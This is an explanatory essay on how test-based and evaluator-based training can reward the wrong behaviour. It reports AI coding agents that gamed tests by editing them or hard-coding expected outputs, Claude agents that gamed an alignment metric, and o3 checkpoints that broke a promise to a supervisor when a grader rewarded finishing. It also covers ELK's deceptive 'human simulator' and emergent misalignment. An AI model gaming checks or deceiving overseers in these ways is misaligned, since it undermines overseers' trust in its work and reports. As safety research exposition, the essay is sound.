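The maintainers who run an open-source project read patches before merging them into the project's code. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares maintainers' judgement with the automated tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for merging.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without being told who or what had written them.

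The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated test score. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

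METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 patches, its standard error is about 7 percentage points. Even if the true baseline were 54%, two standard errors lower, the gap would still be 15 or 16 points, so the main finding is fairly secure. The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker, and it largely disappears when METR includes only the models that were the best of their time.

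The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The study used one benchmark and one agent set-up, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use.

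METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, it found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 tasks. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, because unfair tests would be more common among those tasks. METR's 27 tasks were not a random sample either.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so incorrect programs had passed the tests. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch can be functionally correct, meaning that it does everything the specification requires, and still be unacceptable.

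*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Cognition that separately grades whether a patch works, breaks nothing else, changes only what it needs to, follows the project's style and includes useful tests. The model's tests must fail on the old code, since a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix worked.

In one FrontierCode task, the model has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. The maintainer wanted every line of a multi-line warning to go through this function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through it and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, only the first line will end up there.

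No test of the program's present output can detect this difference. Two programs that behave identically are equally correct, but a maintainer can still find one acceptable and the other not.

This concept is also looser than correctness, as the 68% acceptance rate for human patches suggests. FrontierCode assesses it with criteria that maintainers write for each task. A language model applies the criteria about quality, and its verdicts can also be wrong. Cognition has kept revising the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists version 2.0 as the current one.

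### When the tests supply the reward

Faulty tests in a benchmark produce a misleading score. In reinforcement learning they also change the model, because training makes it more likely to write whatever code passed. The damage depends on how hard the tasks are.

Suppose a developer trains a model on tests with the error rates that Datacurve reported for SWE-bench Pro. If half of the model's attempts are correct, 38% of all attempts are correct and pass, and about 4% are wrong and pass, so about 90% of the rewarded programs are correct. On harder tasks, where only one attempt in ten is correct, 7.6% of attempts are correct and pass, and 7.65% are wrong and pass. About half of the rewarded programs are then wrong, even though the tests' error rates are the same.

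If those wrong programs share a feature, such as a way of passing the tests without doing the task, training will make that feature more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it might change the tests. Tests that reject correct programs also distort training. The pylint tests reward a model for guessing or remembering a function's name, and the reversed "is not one of" tests reward it for reproducing a bug.

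Selection by test score can have this effect even without any training. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a written specification, visible tests and hidden tests. One task was to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent produced a series of versions, and a search procedure favoured those that did best on the visible tests. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search settled on a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

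Such blatant cases were rare. More often, the agents built parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test, each of which covered a single feature. It passed only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined several features in one query. Zhao and colleagues use the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as their measure of reward hacking. That seems too broad, because combining features is harder, and a program can fail the hidden tests just because the agent that wrote it lacked the skill.

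Zhao and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding tests of combined features to the visible set, and the results support this reading. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others. Better tests helped when the agent could do the work but had lacked a reason to, but not when the work was too hard for it. The researchers acknowledge that the hidden tests are also a finite suite, so a gap of zero wouldn't prove that a program is correct.

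### How often do models game tests?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separated gaming the tests from lack of skill by making honest success impossible. It altered tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the specification, and models were told to follow the specification if the two conflicted. A model that passed must have broken that instruction. When a single expected value was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench and 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

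These rates come from a situation designed to provoke gaming, so they don't tell us how often it happens in ordinary work. The models could also see and edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. Still, the same set-up allowed Zhong and colleagues to compare remedies on tasks whose tests contradicted each other:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Gaming rate before | Gaming rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
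| Stricter instructions | Self-contained problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Self-contained problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | Real projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to report a faulty task and stop | Real projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions were to implement the specification and pass all the tests, but no code could do both on these tasks. The strictest were to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the specification. Some of the gaming therefore came from unclear instructions about what counted as success. But clearer wording reduced gaming much less on real projects, and the option to stop had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models.

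Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the unaltered tasks because they lost useful information about what the program should do. Letting the models read the tests but not change them preserved their performance on these tasks. It also stopped the Claude models from editing the tests, their most common method of gaming, but left other methods open.

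Anthropic's tests on impossible coding problems found lower but still substantial rates of gaming in 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of these tests, gives 45% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview. An instruction against gaming lowered these rates to 37.5% and 20%. According to AllThings.How, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was also 45% by default but fell to 12.5% with the instruction. A model can therefore become much better at obeying such an instruction without changing its default behaviour.

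None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training. For evidence of that effect, Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman, in which reinforcement learning after initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite work by Khalifa and colleagues, in which cheating in just 1% of the fine-tuning examples led to severe gaming in later reinforcement learning.

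Hidden tests give less protection in training than these results might suggest. They stop a model from copying expected values into its program, but the reward still depends on passing the tests. Over thousands of tasks, training can reinforce any habit that the tests fail to penalise, such as ignoring rare inputs. A model may also learn to predict what the tests will contain. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which classifies reward hacking by coding agents, includes cases in which agents reasoned about hidden tests while deciding on their final patch. On the Django task, GPT-5.2 similarly predicted in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Such a prediction can lead to correct code, but when the tests and the specification disagree, it can also lead a model to write the program it expects to pass.

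## Does training on correct answers teach a model to answer correctly?

A question-answering model gets its reward from an evaluator, the person or program that marks its answers. When the evaluator rightly marks an answer as correct, that answer is an example of two concepts: "the true answer" and "the answer this evaluator would approve". When the evaluator is wrong, as when an annotator thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the approved answer is an example of only the second. More marks from the same evaluator therefore can't make the model more likely to learn the first concept instead of the second.

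### The diamond and the camera

To explain the problem, Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery, which is too complicated for people to control. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

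Footage may appear to show a diamond only because a robber has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent what the robber did somewhere in its internal calculations, even though the footage never shows it. The problem of training a model to report such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Training may produce either the direct translator, which reports what the predictor has calculated, or the human simulator, which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. Both give the same answers in all the training cases. If a robber leaves a convincing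 fake, however, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". A search that relied on the simulator would favour plans that fool people.

One proposed remedy is to take the labels from someone who knows more than the observer. An operator runs the vault, tries to deceive the observer watching the footage, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator labels the case "tampered", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong and the direct translator gets it right.

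But a third reporter also gets it right, by simulating a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. Any trick that a human operator can devise is within human understanding, so this reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the translator does. It fails only when the AI system exploits something that no person knows about, such as an obscure physical effect that corrupts the computer's memory. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the operator AI assistants, but the result is similar because a reporter could simulate the best-informed human instead.

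They count a training method as a failure if they can describe one coherent situation that defeats it, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Labels from better-informed labelers do reduce the cases in which the two kinds of reporter give different answers.

### Truthful answers and honest ones

Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the model's best guess, meaning the most probable value given the model's picture of the world and its observations.

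An answer can be honest without being truthful. Suppose a football referee can't see whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly thinks they took bribes, and so overrules a correct call. That call is also honest and untruthful, but the error comes from the referee's false belief about the linesmen rather than from the information they gave.

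Developers usually can't observe a model's best guess, so they can't reward honesty directly. Instead, they can reward true answers to questions they can check. Friedl and colleagues show that this is a reasonable substitute. A model rewarded for true answers does best by giving its best guess, even though that guess may be wrong. If the available information settles the answer and the model is capable enough, its best guess will always be right, so the honest answer and the true answer will be the same.

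The problem arises with "latent" variables, which are facts that developers can't observe and so can't use directly to set the reward. Whether a model answers honestly about these facts depends on how it generalises from the questions that developers could mark.

### Two goals with the same best policy

In the formal model, a policy is a rule for choosing answers, and an agent is anything that supplies a policy for each distribution of cases. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward on each one. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals, U and V, if the same policies are best for both on every training distribution.

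In Friedl and colleagues' example, a model learns to label code from an engineer's verdicts. One reward function, U, rewards the correct label, and another, V, rewards the label the engineer would give. These labels are always the same in training, so the environment is ambiguous between U and V. On code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, the best policy for V scores very badly on U.

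Their definition of goal misgeneralisation has two conditions. First, the agent is robustly capable on the training distributions, as measured by the training objective. Second, on some new distributions, it is robustly capable at a different goal, but its policies are far from the best available when measured by the training objective. The second condition separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill, so a model that fails by labelling unfamiliar code at random hasn't misgeneralised its goal.

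Lemma 1 states that if training may output any agent that is robustly capable in training, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a sharply different V, then training may output an agent that misgeneralises. The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that follows the best policy for V on every distribution, including those outside training.
2. Because of the ambiguity, its policies on the training distributions are also best for U.
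3. It is therefore one of the agents that training may output.
4. Outside training there is a distribution on which every policy that is best for V does very badly by U, so there the agent fails.

### With mistakes in the marks, and without

Theorem 5.1 shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a generalisation of the human simulator to any source of marks.

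Suppose the engineer overlooks one kind of fault in 70% of the snippets that contain it, and the model can recognise the fault but can't tell which snippets the engineer will misjudge. The model is then rewarded 70% of the time for labelling a snippet with this fault "correct" and 30% of the time for labelling it "incorrect", so the best policy in training is to label all snippets with this fault "correct".

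If the engineer overlooked the fault in only 20% of the snippets, "incorrect" would earn the reward 80% of the time, so the honest label would still be best for a model that gives a single answer and scores 1 or 0. The engineer's errors matter more under a loss that scores probabilities, because the model then does best by predicting a 20% chance that the engineer will write "correct".

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator marks every training case correctly but would make mistakes on some distribution outside training. The environment is then ambiguous between "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would give", so Lemma 1 applies. If training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may still output the evaluation simulator.

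The theorems cover only questions about the value of a single variable, and they assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables. Theorem 5.1 also requires that the model's answers affect nothing except its reward. If the developers and the model used different variables, the problem would probably be harder, since the model might have nothing in its picture of the world that corresponds to the word "diamond".

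### What if training has a preference?

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the premise of indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. If training may output any agent with a perfect training score, and the evaluation simulator has such a score, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The broader version in Friedl and colleagues' abstract, that no feedback-based strategy depending only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, also needs this premise.

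Real learners have an inductive bias that picks one hypothesis among those that fit. If it reliably picked the honest one, Theorem 5.2 would not apply. But the definition refers to what the developers know, so a bias towards honesty that nobody has established doesn't let them rule out the simulator. Theorem 5.1 is harder to avoid, because there the simulator earns a higher reward than the honest agent, and a bias has to outweigh that difference.

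Christiano and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple rules might favour honesty, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts among the predictor's calculations. In their counterexample, the predictor represents the room in very fine detail, as atoms or fields. The translation into "there are two people here" could then become very long, while the model of a person stays the same size.

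The LessWrong post *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* argues that a model of the world that includes people already contains information about what they would say. A mimic only has to look up "the person's answer to this question", and can treat the question as a string of characters without understanding it. An honest model has to connect its internal representations to the meanings of words. It might reuse the connections made by the people in its world model, but this won't work if the world model represents those people as neurons. If it represents their reasoning instead, the honest model could copy their mistakes.

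The two arguments differ on whether the model of a person has to be learned from scratch. A language model has already largely learned one from pretraining on human text, so simplicity favors honesty less than Christiano and colleagues' first argument suggests.

They find a preference for fast computation more promising. The direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has reached, whereas the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning again. This preference fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation. They leave open whether a cleverly chosen dataset could prevent that.

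### Strong students with weak teachers

Experiments can test which way the bias of actual models points. In an influential early attempt, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible human with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

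PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

The students, models from the GPT-4 family, almost always beat their teachers. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the weakest teachers and over 40% with teachers close to their own size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer, which was the task closest to real training.

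The students also copied their teachers' mistakes, since they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must share at least half of the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced the copying further. The added term raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the strongest student.

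This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.1, which is about agents that fit the marks as well as possible. Burns and colleagues expected a PGR of zero if a student fitted unlimited weak labels perfectly, but their students had limited data and a useful bias from pretraining. When the student was much larger than the model that labelled its data, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the true answers.

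They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. A large model may have no ready-made representation of a small model's mistakes, but it has a very good one of human mistakes. The pretraining text also already contained human-level answers to tasks like these, but it would not contain such answers to questions beyond any human's ability.

### Easy, flawed and home-made labels

Later theory supports the warning about training for too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance from the teacher's quality, and advises against training so hard that the student fits the teacher's errors. The type of error also matters. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites work in which students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct them, and tries to learn which of a teacher's labels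 to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where the teacher or the unlabelled data has a systematic bias, and proposes a remedy for the resulting failures.

Another option is to mark only easy cases, which people can get right. Findings conflict on how well this prepares a model for hard cases. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study in which training on easy examples worked almost as well on hard tests as training on hard ones, and another in which easy examples brought minimal gains. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small problems helped with larger ones under every method tried except plain supervised fine-tuning. These comparisons measure skill on harder problems without testing cases where a fallible evaluator's answer differs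 from the true one, so they provide little evidence about which answer a model would give.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs no evaluator. The algorithm searches for a set of model-generated labels that cohere with one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. On three tasks, including a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, this matched training on correct labels and beat training on labels from crowdworkers. This is good evidence that pretrained models can contain better answers than their human teachers supply. But coherence is also a proxy for correctness, since a system of popular beliefs can be coherent and still be wrong. Christiano and colleagues had already pointed out that a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its story consistent.

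*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the flawed evaluators but tells the model during training how good each one is. Developers then ask the trained model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. If no training label came from such an evaluator, the result again depends on how the model extrapolates.

The highest recovery figure comes from small open models. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week on the weak-to-strong problem and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the measure in ways it had not anticipated, and according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production". The agents could also send their attempts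 to a server for scoring. Computing a PGR requires the true answers, so developers can't have such a server for questions that nobody can answer.

### Whose preference does the model follow?

A model that pursues its evaluator's approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intention, as long as the evaluator rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believes its evaluator rewards. They call the evaluator a "grader" and a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

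They worked with checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides. In these documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. They then measured how much more often the first copy writes comprehensions than the second.

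The opposition between the grader and the users matters because a model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three choices of coding style on 14 sets of coding tasks, testing conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and mixed on others. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, behaviour changed comparatively little over training, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to authority in general.

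They then tried a choice with more at stake. In one coding task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can complete the task only by using it. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
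|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions. The same pattern appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify a report.

The method also passed a check on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained to cheat on coding tests. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had a weaker tendency to cheat. The method worked less well on a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please users, which still appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

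All the evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways. And a broken promise is not a false answer to a factual question, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate an evaluation simulator in the sense of Theorem 5.2. It does bear on the premise of indifference, because training in this run seems to have favored the grader.

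A better grader would not fully solve this. Højmark and colleagues point out in a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a model which has learned to pursue approval may behave differently when nobody is grading, even if the grader never made a mistake.

### Questions with an independent check

For some questions, the evaluator makes no mistakes that the model could learn to copy. Anyone can check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply to these questions, because it requires a distribution on which the evaluator makes mistakes. "The true answer" and "the answer the checker would approve" have the same extension here, just as "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" do. Users also don't have to trust the model, because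 they can run the check themselves.

Other questions can be checked later. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Developers can likewise train a model on forecasts whose outcomes are now known, or pay for a better measurement on a sample of cases. Marks based on these results can differ from those the evaluator would have given, so they can reward a true answer that the evaluator would have marked wrong. They don't cover events that left no record, and in the SmartVault the system might be able to fool the new sensor too.

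For code, developers can often verify the label "incorrect" but not the label "correct". If a model labels a program "incorrect", they can ask for an input on which it fails, run the program and compare the output with the specification. For example, the input [1,8,2] exposes the fault in the program that returns the larger of the first and last elements instead of the largest number. Without a proof, developers have no similarly short way to confirm that a program is correct. Calling faulty code correct is therefore the hardest error to catch, and it is also the error that training rewards when the engineer overlooks a bug.

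## What does a model learn when its examples fit more than one concept?

Even correctly labeled examples can fit more than one concept. To find out which concept a model learns, researchers train it on examples where two concepts agree and then test it on examples where they differ.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a wide variety of levels and rewarded them only for getting the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so the training levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end". When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it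 to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin still hits it sometimes, so raw scores are misleading. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, and more reliably still when that share was larger. In the other levels, an agent that always went right would reach the coin anyway, so only the levels with a randomly placed coin could train it to pursue the coin rather than always go right.

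Variety worked less well in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese. At first the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, presumably because an agent following a nearly correct rule loses little reward.

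In another maze, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits both finding lines and finding yellow things, so whether this choice is a failure depends on which one the researchers wanted.

Even a single agent can learn two different wrong rules. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor moved the agent straight through it all 114 times the agent got there. Apparently the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

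### Lack of skill or the wrong goal?

A system that does badly on new cases may lack the skill to do better, or it may be skilfully doing something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a world full of obstacles, and it trained alongside an expert bot that visited them in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lacked the skill to cope and got stuck near the top of the map.

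They then restored the view and replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot past every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe its own past rewards. It had learned "follow the partner" instead of "visit the spheres in the right order". It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random, because it was skilled enough to reach the wrong places reliably.

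Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if a little further tuning would be enough for the model to do the intended task in the new setting. Langosco and colleagues instead compare the explanation that an agent was heading for some goal with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule of movement with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that reliably went to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed by this measure, while one that got lost had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

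*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check. It scores agents on levels where the true goal and the proxy agree, and then scores them by the proxy on levels where the two differ. Although training never rewarded agents for the proxy, those that missed the true goal on the second kind of level often scored well by the proxy, so they had kept their skill.

The distinction affects how likely people are to notice a fault. A stuck agent makes no progress towards any goal, so its failure is obvious. An agent that reaches the end of the level without the coin looks competent, and only someone who knows it was meant to get the coin can see that it failed.

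### Equal scores, different rules

Image classifiers have the same problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could go by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched the label. The architecture of a convolutional network, a type designed for images, would have prevented it from learning this shortcut from the same data.

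A model sometimes learns a shortcut because the shortcut fits the training data better than the intended rule does. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have rested partly on information missing from the photograph. Any model that fits such data as well as possible will use the marks.

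D'Amour and colleagues focused on cases where several rules fit the examples equally well. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

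They found a similar effect in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten versions that differed only in the random starting point for fine-tuning varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. A hospital with that camera would have got a better or worse system by luck, and the standard test would not have shown which it had.

These agents and classifiers are long out of date. Shah and colleagues also say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

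### Ties in language models

Shah and colleagues found an early case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt contained ten sample dialogues about expressions such as j + o − 6, each with exactly two unknown variables. In each dialogue, the model's part was to ask for the two values and then give the answer. Gopher asked the right number of questions when given one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The dialogues fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering". Gopher made the mistake even though the prompt also said to give the answer once all the values were known.

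Larger and better-trained models don't always choose sensibly between concepts that fit the same examples. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints from the pretraining of two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. One prompt listed sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, and then asked for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continues the count would answer 4. On prompts of this kind, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 chose the right answer 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

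The model changed which of two rules it took from the same examples. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady throughout, so it had not lost and regained its general ability. Smaller models more often stuck with the superficial rule, while larger ones switched back and forth on harder tasks.

Another of their tests separates "true" from "sounds true". The examples in the prompt were obvious, such as the true claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the false one that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The models again switched between the two rules during training, and further training did not steadily move them towards "true".

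A single training step barely changed the results, so the switches are not just noise from one step to the next. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the problem but did not remove it. Wen and colleagues conjecture that general and superficial mechanisms compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails.

The tests used models that had not yet been trained as assistants, but the differences can survive that training. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the second scored 29.8%. After general assistant training, the first resisted 53% of attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the second resisted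 21%.

### A lesson broader than the examples

A model can also learn a much broader concept than its developers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The models gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the behaviour spread. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

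Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment. In a more informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security course. This largely removed the misalignment, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the result the same way.

If the models had learned only "write insecure code", the two training sets should have had the same effect, because they contained the same code. The difference must come from the requests. A flawed program is an example of harming the person who asked when a user wants working software, but an example of doing what was asked when a teacher wants a flawed program to show a class. An example therefore consists of both an answer and its context.

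The size principle favoured "powers of two" in the number game, but it doesn't favour a lesson about code here, even though all 6,000 examples are about code. It doesn't apply because the researchers chose the requests, and fine-tuning of this kind commonly scores only the answers, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). "Write insecure code when asked for code" and "do harm whatever the request" can give those 6,000 answers exactly the same probability. When they do, the absence of other topics is no evidence for the narrower rule.

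The control does not give the same result in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with a teaching request. But after 375 steps the order had, if anything, reversed. Judges found misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the models trained on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% of answers from those trained on the teaching version. How much context affects what a model learns may depend on the model, or the effect may be hard to detect when misalignment is this rare.

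### Characters inside the model

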